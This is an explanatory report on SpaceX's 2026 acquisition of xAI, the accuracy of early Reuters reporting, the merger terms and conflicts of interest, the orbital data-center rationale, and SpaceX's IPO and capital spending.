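# The SpaceX–xAI merger and the plan for AI data centers in orbit

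## What Reuters reported on January 29, 2026

On January 29, 2026, Reuters reported that Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and his artificial intelligence company, xAI, were discussing a merger. The talks were about a deal that would come before SpaceX's first sale of shares to the public, which was planned for later that year. Reuters connected the talks with Musk's promotion of orbital data centers, which are satellites that carry computers, run AI software on solar power and send the results to Earth. Four days later, SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI.

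Such satellites are attractive because a solar panel in a suitable orbit gets sunlight almost all the time, and the computers need neither land nor a connection to the electricity grid. But a rocket has to lift every kilogram of the equipment, technicians cannot easily reach a broken part, and there is no air or water outside the satellite to carry heat away. In January 2026 it was an open question whether the advantages outweighed the disadvantages, and the merger gave many investors a financial stake in the answer.

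### The companies

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002. Its Falcon rockets changed the launch business because SpaceX can land and reuse their boosters. The rockets also let SpaceX quickly launch its own satellite network, Starlink, which sells internet access. A customer's antenna exchanges signals with satellites passing overhead, and the satellites can pass data to one another by laser. The article *xAI Blasts Off* reported that in early 2026 Starlink had 9 million customers and nearly 11,000 satellites, more than any other operator. The satellites fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where signals take only a few thousandths of a second to reach the surface.

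Starship is SpaceX's largest rocket, and the orbital plan depends on it. SpaceX designed both Starship stages to fly repeatedly, whereas Falcon discards its upper stage on each flight. Starship was still in development when the Reuters report appeared, and had made its 11th test flight in October 2025.

xAI is much younger. Musk founded it in 2023 to build an AI that he described as "truth seeking", as Fortune (2026) recounted. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns statistical patterns from huge quantities of text and uses them to write answers). In 2025 xAI also took over X, the social network once called Twitter, in a share swap that gave it X's data and a ready audience for Grok. Sophia and Babu, in *Tesla climbs as SpaceX merger talks fuel Musk empire consolidation hopes*, put the price at $45 billion.

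SpaceX was a much stronger business than xAI. It had government contracts, a growing satellite service and few credible competitors. xAI had billions of dollars of debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Musk's companies were already investing in and buying from one another before any merger. SpaceX agreed in 2025 to invest $2 billion in xAI. Tesla, the electric car maker that Musk also runs, sold xAI $430 million worth of large batteries that year, and the day before the Reuters report it disclosed that it would invest about $2 billion in xAI.

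An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. SpaceX's shares had been open only to large accredited investors, according to the Miami Herald's *Stocks and funds to watch as SpaceX prepares for an IPO*, but after an IPO anyone with a brokerage account could buy them. Neither SpaceX nor xAI had struggled to raise money privately, CNN (2026) noted, but a stock market listing would let them raise more. The timing of a merger also mattered, because if the companies combined before the IPO, everyone who bought SpaceX shares would also be buying into xAI, including its debts and its need for computers.

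### Computing and electricity

That demand comes from how AI developers build and run their models. An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips, with the power, cooling and network equipment they need. The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of linked chips process large amounts of text, images or code and gradually adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model until its predictions improve. One training run can last for months. In inference, chips run the finished model, for example to answer a question someone asks Grok. Each request is a short job, and an operator can send separate requests to separate machines. Training is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly. In orbit, chips on different satellites would have to exchange those results by laser over long distances instead of through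 short cables.

Both kinds of work use electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The industry therefore often describes computing capacity, or "compute", by the power the chips draw. A small room heater uses about a kilowatt. A gigawatt is a million times as much, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and AI developers now plan data centers on that scale. xAI trains its models on Colossus, a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee.

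Electricity supply became a limit because a developer with enough money can buy and install chips within months, while a new power station or high-voltage line often takes years to plan, license and build, and neighbors may object. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Elon Musk is merging SpaceX and xAI to build data centers* that, when Musk announced the completed merger, he argued that data centers on the ground need "immense amounts of power and cooling" and that this harms the environment and the communities around them.

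Musk went further in the same announcement, writing that the world's demand for electricity for AI "simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions, even in the near term". Oreskovic (2026), who quoted the sentence, described orbital data centers as unproven and largely theoretical. New power supplies on the ground are slow to build and often unwelcome, which is a reason to look for alternatives, but it does not follow that the ground cannot supply the power at all. Musk was also about to sell shares in SpaceX when he made this claim. Even if he is right about the shortage, satellites would still have to arrive sooner or cost less than the power stations they are supposed to replace.

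### The evidence behind the report

Wang and Roulette (2026) based *Musk's SpaceX in merger talks with xAI ahead of planned IPO* on one source briefed on the matter and two company filings in Nevada. The source asked for anonymity because the discussions were confidential. Musk, SpaceX and xAI did not respond to requests for comment.

Most of the report's details came from this one person, who said that SpaceX and xAI were in talks and that xAI's shareholders would exchange their shares for SpaceX shares under the proposal. Some xAI executives might be able to take cash instead. The person also said the two Nevada entities existed to carry out the transaction. But nobody had signed a final agreement, and the timing and structure could still change.

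The filings were firmer evidence, but only of the two entities' creation and management. Both were created on January 21, eight days before the report. One was a limited liability company with SpaceX and its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, as managing members. Johnsen was the only officer of the other. Wang and Roulette found nothing in the filings about the entities' purpose or their part in any deal, and Johnsen did not respond to a request for comment.

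Reuters did not print the entities' names, but Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV later carried, said both contained the phrase "merger sub". This is short for merger subsidiary, an empty company that a buyer creates to merge with the business it is acquiring, so that the buyer itself doesn't have to. A company has little reason to form two of these unless it is preparing a merger. However, neither news organization reported finding a target's name in the filings, and Bloomberg cited the filings in a story about a possible merger with Tesla. The public documents on January 29 therefore supported the claim that SpaceX was preparing to merge with some company, but the claim that the company was xAI rested on what people had told reporters in confidence.

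The merger contract, which SpaceX later filed with its IPO documents, shows that the anonymous person was right about the parties, the means of payment and the use of the Nevada entities. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) is dated January 31, two days after the Reuters story, and names the two entities as K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC, both wholly owned by SpaceX. There were two because the merger had two steps. K2 Merger Sub Inc. would first merge into xAI, making xAI a SpaceX subsidiary, and xAI would immediately afterwards merge into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. The contract provides for an exchange of shares, with a cash option for shareholders defined as "Service Providers".

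Reuters said it could not determine the value of the deal, the main reason for it, or when it might happen.

The best available guide to each company's value was what investors had recently paid for its shares. SpaceX was worth $800 billion at the price of a recent sale of insiders' shares, which made it the most valuable private company in the world. xAI was worth $230 billion, a valuation that the Wall Street Journal had reported in November and that xAI matched in January when it raised $20 billion from investors. At those prices, the combined company would have been worth $1.03 trillion, and xAI's former owners would have held about 22% of it. These estimates use only past prices. Neither company's shares traded on an open market, and the actual division would depend on how many SpaceX shares the two sides, both controlled by Musk, agreed to give for each xAI share. Bloomberg later reported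 in *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the deal, that it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

Reuters could not determine the deal's primary rationale, and this gap matters more for the orbital plan. Near the top of their story, Wang and Roulette wrote that a merger would give "fresh momentum" to SpaceX's effort to put data centers in orbit, but they did not attribute this to the person briefed on the talks. The sentence describes a likely effect of the merger. The report contains no evidence that anyone had proposed the merger for the sake of orbital data centers, though readers could easily take that as the motive, particularly since Reuters also quoted Musk's claim at Davos the week before that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years.

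Reuters reported that space-based processing aims to lower the cost of the computing power that trains and runs models such as Grok. Google was also studying data centers in space, under the name Project Suncatcher, and Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, had announced a communications network of thousands of satellites. Wang and Roulette called the idea of space-based processing risky because AI investment changes quickly and unpredictably. Analysts and some industry executives doubted that the energy savings would cover the extra cost of adapting the systems to space.

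Caleb Henry of Quilty Analytics, a research and advisory firm for the space industry, was the only outside analyst Reuters quoted on the benefits of a merger. He said that xAI could strengthen SpaceX's position in the competition for large Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon wanted more AI in its military networks, and xAI already had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply it with Grok products. Earlier in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said during a visit to SpaceX's site at Starbase, Texas, that the military would build Grok into its networks. SpaceX was also building hundreds of classified satellites for a US intelligence agency under Starshield, the national security version of Starlink, with sensors that would use AI to help track moving targets. None of this requires a data center in orbit. Since xAI had won its Pentagon contract without belonging to SpaceX, Henry's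 argument is about a better position in future bidding rather than access that xAI lacked.

xAI's need for money offers another possible motive. A company with heavy debts and expensive computers to buy has good reason to join a richer one, whatever happens in space. The merger contract does not settle the matter. In its opening clauses the directors declare the transaction advisable, fair and in the shareholders' best interests, and they give no business reason for it.

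### The Tesla alternative and the first reactions

About four hours after its first story, Reuters published *Elon Musk's SpaceX said to consider merger with Tesla, Bloomberg News reports* (Babu, 2026), which relayed Bloomberg's report that SpaceX was considering a merger with Tesla, with xAI as an alternative. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Said to Consider Merger With Tesla or xAI* (2026) also relied on several unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said SpaceX had discussed whether a merger with Tesla was feasible and that some investors were pushing for it. Some of them said SpaceX was separately exploring a deal with xAI before the IPO.

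Bloomberg's report supported the Reuters account because Bloomberg had its own sources on the xAI talks, though the two newsrooms may have shared some of them. It also made the merger look less settled, since Musk was evidently considering more than one plan. Bloomberg's sources stressed that he had made no final decision and that the companies might stay separate. They thought a deal could attract infrastructure funds and state investment funds from the Middle East, and one thought it might need a large amount of financing.

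Bloomberg also considered how each merger would serve the orbital plan. xAI could be a customer, since it needed enormous amounts of computing capacity and SpaceX might one day provide it from orbit, "if the company can make the engineering work". Tesla could be a supplier, because its energy storage systems might help satellites use solar power. The plan could justify either merger, which is a reason to be cautious about treating it as the cause of one. The IPO money had other uses too. Johnsen had told employees in December that it would help pay for an "insane flight rate" for Starship and possibly a base on the moon. According to Bloomberg's sources, SpaceX was considering a listing in June and might try to raise as much as $50 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

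Musk's only public response was to answer "Yeah" on X to a post that called SpaceX a future "Dyson Swarm company". A Dyson swarm, an idea from science fiction, is a vast number of satellites around a star that collect its energy. Teslarati's *Rumored SpaceX-xAI merger gets apparent confirmation from Elon Musk* treated this as an apparent confirmation of the talks. The reply is weak confirmation of a merger, because Musk may have been agreeing only with the vision of solar-powered satellites.

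Traders were unconvinced that a deal was close, even after the Reuters report. Late on January 29, prices on Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, implied a 48% chance that SpaceX and xAI would merge by the middle of the year and a 16% chance that Tesla and xAI would. Both figures come from Reuters' *SpaceX-Tesla-xAI Merger May Create Musk Conglomerate* (2026), a longer story that collected investors' views.

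The investors in that story mostly discussed which combination they would prefer. Gene Munster, managing partner of Deepwater Asset Management, thought it "highly likely" that xAI would end up with either SpaceX or Tesla. He found a merger with Tesla compelling because xAI could improve its plans for robots and self-driving vehicles. Dennis Dick, chief market strategist at Stock Trader Network and a Tesla shareholder, welcomed any consolidation because he thought Musk had too many companies and was spreading himself too thin. The next day, as Tesla's shares rose by nearly 5%, Andrew Rocco, a stock strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Sophia and Babu that most people who invest in Tesla or SpaceX are betting on Musk, and that having one company would focus his attention.

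Ross Gerber, who runs the investment firm Gerber Kawasaki, imagined a group of overvalued companies combining into "one big overvalued mess run by Elon". But he also said a single company would be "much more attractive" as an investment because it would be a straightforward bet on Musk. Gerber's firm and Munster's both had money in xAI, so neither man was a disinterested judge. Their arguments also had little to do with whether computers would work well in orbit, and Gerber's would apply just as well if SpaceX never launched a data center.

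The Verge (2026) pointed out that a merger would give SpaceX a chatbot, Grok, that was already under European Union investigation over sexualized deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. The longer Reuters story warned that a large deal might complicate the IPO, even as it added momentum to the orbital plan. It also said, next to the Davos quotation, that Musk's projected timelines rarely come true.

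The merger moved faster than Polymarket traders had expected. On Friday, January 30, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, for permission to operate up to one million data-center satellites. Its contract with xAI is dated January 31.

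## The merger of February 2026

SpaceX and xAI signed their merger contract on Saturday, January 31, and SpaceX completed the purchase on Monday, February 2. It paid in its own shares, but xAI's staff had the option of taking cash. Bloomberg reported valuations of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. At those valuations, xAI's owners received about 20% of the combined company, slightly less than the two companies' earlier valuations had implied.

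### The exchange of shares

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. This ratio is $75.46 divided by $526.59, two prices in the contract that SpaceX filed. Eligible xAI staff could take $75.46 in cash for each xAI share, and SpaceX valued its own shares at $526.59 when it withheld tax from stock awards. Some early coverage confused the two prices. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, gave $526.59 as the price of an xAI share, which would have made xAI worth about seven times as much.

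For example, an investor with 1,000 xAI shares was due 143.3 SpaceX shares at the ratio of 0.1433, and received 144 because the contract rounds fractions up. At the merger price of $526.59 each, they were worth about $75,800. On May 4, 2026, SpaceX split its shares five for one, so the investor then had 720 shares and the equivalent merger price fell to about $105.32 a share. The split did not change the value of the holding, but the lower price is the correct one to compare with SpaceX's later share price.

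Few xAI shareholders could choose cash instead of SpaceX shares. The contract offered that choice to current and former employees, contractors, consultants and directors, but only for shares they already fully owned, and it excluded Musk and his trust. Outside investors had to take SpaceX shares, though Nevada law let shareholders who had not consented to the merger demand the fair value of their shares in cash.

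No stock market had set either price. Investors in xAI's January funding round had paid the same $75.46 a share, so the merger gave them no profit. The $250 billion valuation was higher than the $230 billion reported for that round, probably because it included more shares. The contract lists about 3.34 billion shares, including options, stock awards and unfinished purchases. At $75.46 each, they come to $252 billion.

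SpaceX's share price had risen much faster. In September 2025, SpaceX had agreed to pay the satellite company EchoStar partly in shares valued at $212 each before the split. The merger price was nearly two and a half times that. The high price helped SpaceX's existing shareholders, because the company had to give fewer shares to xAI's owners.

Tesla was one of those owners. Its new $2 billion investment, which it had announced as a stake in xAI, became 3,798,039 SpaceX shares, worth almost exactly $2 billion at the merger price. SpaceX issued the shares after a regulatory review ended on March 12. They gave Tesla's shareholders an indirect stake of less than 1% in SpaceX.

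### One person in control of both companies

When a company buys an unrelated business, it normally adds that business to its accounts from the day of the purchase. It records the acquired assets at their current value and enters any extra amount it paid as "goodwill". A merger is "under common control" if the same person controls both companies before and after the deal. Because control has not changed hands, the buyer instead carries over the assets at the values already in the other company's books.

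SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its IPO prospectus, explains that Musk held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X. SpaceX therefore restated its past accounts as if it had owned X since Musk bought it in October 2022 and xAI since it began operating in March 2023. The restated net loss of $4.9 billion for 2025 covers all three businesses, so it cannot be compared directly with earlier reports of SpaceX's profits.

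The restatement also keeps the $250 billion price off the balance sheet. SpaceX recorded no new goodwill from the merger, and the combined company's assets at the end of 2025 had a total book value of $92 billion. If xAI turns out to be worth much less than $250 billion, SpaceX will have no goodwill from the deal to write down, as a company normally would after overpaying. SpaceX reports results for a combined AI segment but did not provide separate financial statements for xAI and X.

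Common control also creates a conflict of interest, because someone who controls both companies can gain from a price that is unfair to one group of shareholders. As a hypothetical example, suppose he owns 40% of the buyer and 60% of the target, and the buyer pays $10 billion too much. He loses $4 billion as an owner of the buyer but gains $6 billion as an owner of the target, while the buyer's other shareholders lose $6 billion. If his holdings were reversed, he would gain from a price that was too low.

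Companies often handle such a conflict by having independent directors negotiate the price, or by requiring approval from a majority of the shareholders who have no stake in the other company. The merger contract did not require that shareholder vote. SpaceX needed approval only from holders of a majority of its voting power, which Musk had by himself. xAI needed a majority of all its votes and a majority of the votes attached to its preferred shares, which investors usually buy in funding rounds.

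SpaceX's directors approved the merger unanimously, according to the contract's opening clauses, which do not mention a committee of independent directors. SpaceX may still have used one, since a merger contract need not describe how a board reached its decision. xAI's "sole director" declared the deal fair to xAI's shareholders. This was almost certainly Musk, because the prospectus lists him as a director of xAI before the merger. Musk also signed the contract for xAI, and Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer of SpaceX, signed for SpaceX. Musk was SpaceX's chief executive and had a large part in setting Johnsen's pay.

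At least one other SpaceX director had interests on both sides. Antonio Gracias runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI. An xAI subsidiary must pay Valor about $13.6 billion under two leases that began before the merger, one of which was amended soon after it. Valor could be more confident of payment once xAI belonged to a richer company, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments.

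SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy for its audit committee to review transactions with insiders, but only when it completed the IPO. Morgan Stanley advised SpaceX on buying xAI and later helped sell SpaceX's shares to the public. The contract and the prospectus contain little evidence that anyone independent of Musk bargained for SpaceX's other shareholders. This does not prove that the price was unfair, and outside investors had recently paid the same price for xAI's shares.

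### The reason Musk gave

Musk explained the merger in a memo on SpaceX's website on February 2. *Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI (and X)* (Peters, 2026) reproduced the opening, in which Musk wrote that the companies' mission was to "make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". *xAI Blasts Off* interpreted this as a fanciful description of very advanced AI.

In the practical part of the memo, Musk first claimed that electricity supplies on the ground could not keep up with AI. In the long term, he wrote, "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale", a line that Condon and O'Brien (2026) used as their headline. He reasoned that even a millionth of the Sun's output is more than a million times the energy that civilization now uses, so AI could grow to use that much energy only in space. Universe Today quoted his summary of the advantage, "It's always sunny in space!"

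Musk also made a commercial argument, which appears in the nearly complete text in SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*. The need to launch thousands of Starlink satellites had pushed SpaceX to improve its Falcon rockets and fly them more often. He expected data-center satellites to do the same for Starship, with launches eventually adding 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year. Later, factories on the Moon would build satellites from lunar material, and income from orbital computing would help pay for bases there and a civilization on Mars.

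This argument supports building orbital data centers but does not explain why SpaceX had to own xAI to build them. xAI could have rented computers in orbit as a customer. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, a rival AI developer, for a monthly fee. Ownership might still help, because few outside customers would commit to untested satellites, while a parent company can direct its own AI business to use them. Musk described the merged company as "vertically-integrated", meaning it would own several stages of production, but he did not spell out this advantage.

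Musk's pay offers some evidence that SpaceX takes the plan seriously. In the merger, SpaceX took over a stock award that xAI had granted him in November 2025. In March 2026 it replaced the award with about 302 million restricted shares (split-adjusted). They vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and completes data centers beyond Earth capable of "100 terawatts of compute per year". In the memo, Musk described a path to launching only one terawatt a year from Earth, so the target probably depends on the lunar factories. However, SpaceX set this condition seven weeks after the merger, and Musk can vote the shares even if they never vest.

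### Other explanations

The best-documented alternative explanation is that xAI needed money. Bloomberg called the merger a "lifeline" for a company burdened with debt. The restated accounts show that at the end of 2025 xAI owed about $3 billion on notes with a 12.5% interest rate, a rate that suggests lenders considered it a risky borrower. X owed another $5.9 billion on a single loan. The AI business had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But xAI had raised $20 billion in January, so investors were still willing to fund it, and "lifeline" is misleading if it suggests that xAI was about to collapse.

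xAI's next funding round might have been harder. AFP's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026) noted that the merger came as funding for AI construction was showing signs of tension, and *xAI Blasts Off* suggested that it could help xAI compete with richer rivals such as Alphabet and Microsoft. By merging before the IPO, xAI gained access to both SpaceX's income and the money that new shareholders would provide. SpaceX's spending fits this explanation well. More than three-quarters of its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to AI, and on April 30 it agreed to pay about $2 billion for gas turbines and related equipment to help power its data centers, which are on the ground. Orbital data centers may still have been a motive, since xAI needed computers before any satellites could be ready, but xAI's immediate need was for money and ordinary power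 plants.

Defense work, the benefit that Caleb Henry had suggested to Reuters, is a weaker explanation. xAI's existing Pentagon contract was worth less than a thousandth of the price SpaceX paid for the company. Future contracts could be far larger, but SpaceX did not need to own an AI developer to use AI in its military work. Wang and Roulette reported that Starlink and Starshield already relied heavily on AI, for example to maneuver satellites automatically. *xAI Blasts Off* suggested that SpaceX could also benefit from using xAI's technology with its own data on building and launching rockets. This is plausible, but SpaceX could get much of this benefit through a supply contract.

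The merger also gave xAI's investors a way to sell their shares, by exchanging stock in an unlisted company for stock in one that was about to go public. Buyers in xAI's Series B funding round had paid $11.97 a share, less than a sixth of the merger price. Buyers in the Series D round had paid $36.56 and roughly doubled their money on paper. These investors had a clear reason to welcome the deal, but that is not evidence that SpaceX made it for their benefit. They received no cash at the time, and their gains would last only if the public was willing to pay a similar price for SpaceX.

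The financial explanation has the most support in the documents. It is also compatible with Musk's account, because a company that hopes to put AI in orbit has to keep its AI business funded until the satellites exist.

### How accurate the Reuters report was

The contract, the prospectus and Musk's memo make it possible to check most of what Wang and Roulette reported on January 29.

| Reuters report | What happened | Assessment |
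|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI were discussing a merger before the IPO | They signed a contract on January 31 and completed the merger on February 2 | Correct |
| xAI shareholders would receive SpaceX shares | They received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share | Correct |
| Some xAI executives might be able to take cash | Current and former staff could do so, but Musk could not | Correct, but the option was wider |
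| Two Nevada entities existed to carry out the deal | SpaceX used both of them in a two-step merger | Correct |
| Nobody had signed a final agreement | The contract carries a date two days later | Consistent with the contract |
| Rockets, Starlink, X and Grok would come under one roof | SpaceX now reports on all of them in its accounts | Correct |
| The deal would give "fresh momentum" to orbital data centers | Musk made them the main theme of his memo | Plausible, but hard to test |

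The report was therefore accurate on every point that can be checked against the documents. Bloomberg's report that SpaceX was also considering a merger with Tesla is harder to judge. SpaceX chose xAI, but it may still have held talks about Tesla.

The claim about momentum is difficult to test because SpaceX was already pursuing the orbital plan. It had applied for its satellite license the day before the date on the merger contract. The deal's value and timing, which Reuters could not determine, became public within days. The public evidence for the merger's main reason is Musk's memo, but neither the contract nor the prospectus's account of the deal gives the directors' business reasons for approving it.

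## The SpaceX stock offering and where the money has gone

In January 2026, several reports connected SpaceX's planned IPO with orbital data centers. Most relied on unnamed people close to the company. A Reuters explainer, NDTV's *Why Elon Musk Wants To Put AI Data Centers In Space*, cited "sources" as saying that part of the proceeds would pay for data-center satellites. *Elon Musk plans blockbuster SpaceX IPO to fund orbital AI data centers* (Çelebi, 2026) cited internal memos about raising tens of billions of dollars. Parekh's *Elon's SpaceX prepping for 2026 mega-IPO* quoted the press report with the fullest explanation. According to people familiar with the matter, orbital data centers had been a medium- or long-term goal until mid-2025, when Musk made them urgent. SpaceX officials expected the satellites to cost tens of billions of dollars and decided that an IPO was the easiest way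 to raise the money.

Named commentators had made the same connection a month earlier. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, had said in 2018 that the company could not go public until it was flying regularly to Mars. The Space Review's *SpaceX, orbital data centers, and the journey to Mars* reported that Andrew Chanin, chief executive of the fund manager ProcureAM, and others thought orbital data centers were a likelier reason for the change of plan than Starship or missions to the Moon and Mars. Mark Boggett, chief executive of the space investment fund Seraphim Space, expected an IPO to give SpaceX "the firepower to accelerate its operations". Some estimates put the proceeds at $20–30 billion. Both men ran funds that could gain from enthusiasm about space companies, and the article includes no cost estimate for the orbital work from either of them.

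In a December memo to employees, Johnsen, the chief financial officer, listed Starship flights, a moon base, AI data centers in space and missions to Mars among the things an IPO would pay for. He did not say how SpaceX would divide the money.

The merger increased what the IPO had to fund. An xAI investor told IFR, a publication about capital markets, that the proceeds could pay off some of the company's debt. Dataconomy (2026) expected SpaceX to raise $50 billion and reported that analysts were concerned xAI's losses would make the shares less attractive. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the deal was probably meant to excite investors and raise both companies' valuations before the IPO, so that the companies could fund their projects.

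### The offering in June

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its IPO by selling 555,555,555 new shares at $135 each. *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, the European version of SpaceX's prospectus, estimates the proceeds at about $74.4 billion after fees and expenses. The shares began trading on June 12, 2026, and closed that day at $160.95, up 19% from the offering price. The IPO was the largest on record until Anthropic's in November 2026.

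The offer price of $135 a share valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion, based on the 13.08 billion shares that existed after the sale. That count includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk can vote but will keep only if SpaceX meets certain targets. For most of those shares, the targets include a Mars colony of a million people. Without the restricted shares, the valuation was about $1.59 trillion. For xAI's former owners, the offer price was 28% higher than the split-adjusted merger price of $105.32.

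The buyers received about 4% of the company and very little control over it. Each share sold in the IPO has one vote, while shares of the class Musk mostly holds have ten each. His voting power fell only from 84.3% to 83.6%. New shareholders therefore cannot make SpaceX build orbital data centers or stop it from building them.

They also paid mainly for profits SpaceX might earn later. After the offering, the company's tangible assets minus its liabilities came to about $8.87 a share, or about 7% of the price.

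### What SpaceX promised to do with the money

In the "Use of proceeds" section of its prospectus, SpaceX said it planned to use the money mainly to expand its "AI compute infrastructure", improve its rockets and launch sites, and enlarge its satellite constellations. Any remaining money would go to general corporate purposes. SpaceX did not give an amount for any of these uses or mention orbital data centers in the section. It told investors that management would have "significant flexibility" in spending the money.

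Orbital data centers could fit under any of the three main purposes. The prospectus defines "AI compute" to include both data centers on the ground and computers in orbit. A better Starship could launch data-center satellites, but it could also launch Starlink satellites or carry cargo to the Moon. "Satellite constellations" could mean satellites for computing or for internet service. SpaceX reserved no specific sum for orbital computing and could spend nothing on it while still keeping to the stated uses.

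SpaceX said in its European prospectus that it might also use IPO proceeds to repay part of a $20 billion bridge loan if it did not find other financing. A bridge loan is a temporary loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding. Repaying the whole $20 billion would take more than a quarter of the net proceeds. SpaceX had signed the loan agreement in March, a month after buying xAI, and the debt was due in September 2027.

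SpaceX expected to start launching data-center satellites "as early as 2028". Its larger goal was to add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit each year, but it gave no date and warned that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Both plans depend on Starship, which SpaceX expected to begin carrying payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026.

Deutsche Bank estimated in early February that orbital data centers would not come close to matching the cost of those on the ground until well into the 2030s, according to *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026). The bank later helped sell SpaceX's shares. By its estimate, people who bought them in June might have to wait a decade for orbital computing to pay off.

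Orbital computing was also a small part of the opportunity that SpaceX described to investors. The company estimated that its businesses could compete for $28.5 trillion of spending, including $22.7 trillion for AI applications used by businesses. AI infrastructure accounted for $2.4 trillion, or about 8%, so an investor could believe most of the estimate without expecting any data centers in orbit.

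### The warning about commercial viability

A prospectus must also describe the risks of buying the shares. In April, Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quoted an early version of SpaceX's prospectus, in which the company warned that its work on orbital computing and industry in space was at an early stage, used unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". Reuters contrasted this warning with Musk's public statements, including his description of orbital data centers as "a no-brainer".

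SpaceX had good reason to be more cautious in the prospectus. US securities law requires companies to disclose important risks, and doing so helps protect them if shareholders later sue over their losses. Since extra warnings do the company little harm and a missing one could be expensive, lawyers tend to include every serious risk they can think of, and a warning does not mean that the company expects the project to fail.

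Other warnings in the prospectus illustrate this. SpaceX told investors that it would probably keep having launch delays and failures, although more than 99% of its Falcon missions had succeeded. The orbital warning also became less specific, and by June 1 it covered chip manufacturing, a lunar economy, human augmentation and travel to Mars as well. SpaceX added that some of these projects needed technologies "that do not exist" but did not specify which, so the phrase is weak evidence about data-center satellites.

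The warning shows that SpaceX was not prepared to tell investors that orbital computing was a proven business, even though elsewhere in the same document it described itself as the only company capable of building orbital computing "at scale". But the warning includes no probability of failure and no specific engineering problem. The missing budget and the 2028 start date are better evidence of how far the plan had progressed.

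### Revenue from computers on the ground

SpaceX's AI business grew very quickly after the IPO, mostly because it rented computers to other AI companies. In May, it had agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus and Colossus II data centers. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. SpaceX made a similar deal with Google in June, according to The Verge's *SpaceX made more revenue as an AI company than a space company*.

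AI revenue rose to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, more than triple the figure a year earlier, and the new lease agreements provided $1.6 billion of it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The AI business still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

In the third quarter, AI revenue nearly tripled again, to $7.56 billion, and overtook revenue from Starlink and SpaceX's other connectivity services. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported total revenue of $14.6 billion and an operating profit of $2.79 billion. Net income was higher, at $4.4 billion, so part of it came from outside the company's normal operations. By then, SpaceX had renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence".

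At the full monthly fee, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter, about half of the segment's revenue. That is a large share to come from one customer, particularly a competitor. After the first three months, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. This may explain why the agreements signed in the second quarter counted as only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, although three years of payments from Anthropic alone would come to about $44 billion.

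SpaceX also expanded its AI software business by buying Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, for $60 billion. It had obtained an option to buy the company in April and would have owed Cursor $10 billion in fees if it had decided against the purchase. The agreement provided for payment in SpaceX shares once SpaceX was public, so the purchase did not use up the IPO money. Paying in shares instead reduced the percentage of SpaceX that existing shareholders owned. At the IPO price, SpaceX would have had to issue about 444 million shares.

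The leases are evidence that other companies will pay for SpaceX's computing capacity, and SpaceX would also need customers for any capacity it built in orbit. But the leases do not support the claim that data centers have to move to space. SpaceX increased its capacity from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June 2026, all of it on the ground. Customers are paying for equipment that SpaceX can already operate and that technicians can repair.

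### Spending on the ground and in orbit

No one can trace the IPO money to particular purchases, because SpaceX combines it with business income and borrowed money. Much of it was unspent at first. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, according to the broker XTB. The best available evidence of where the money has gone is SpaceX's capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and launch pads.

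| Period | AI | Space and connectivity | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | $8.0 billion | $20.7 billion | 61% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $7.7 billion | $2.4 billion | $10.1 billion | 76% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $15.8 billion | $2.6 billion | $18.4 billion | 86% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over $16.4 billion | About $3.2 billion | $19.6 billion | About 84% |

In the first nine months of 2026, SpaceX spent about $48 billion, about $40 billion of it on AI. Most of the second quarter's spending came before the IPO money arrived, so the third quarter is a better guide to how SpaceX used that money. The figures up to March come from the prospectus, and the second-quarter breakdown comes from ICT Business.

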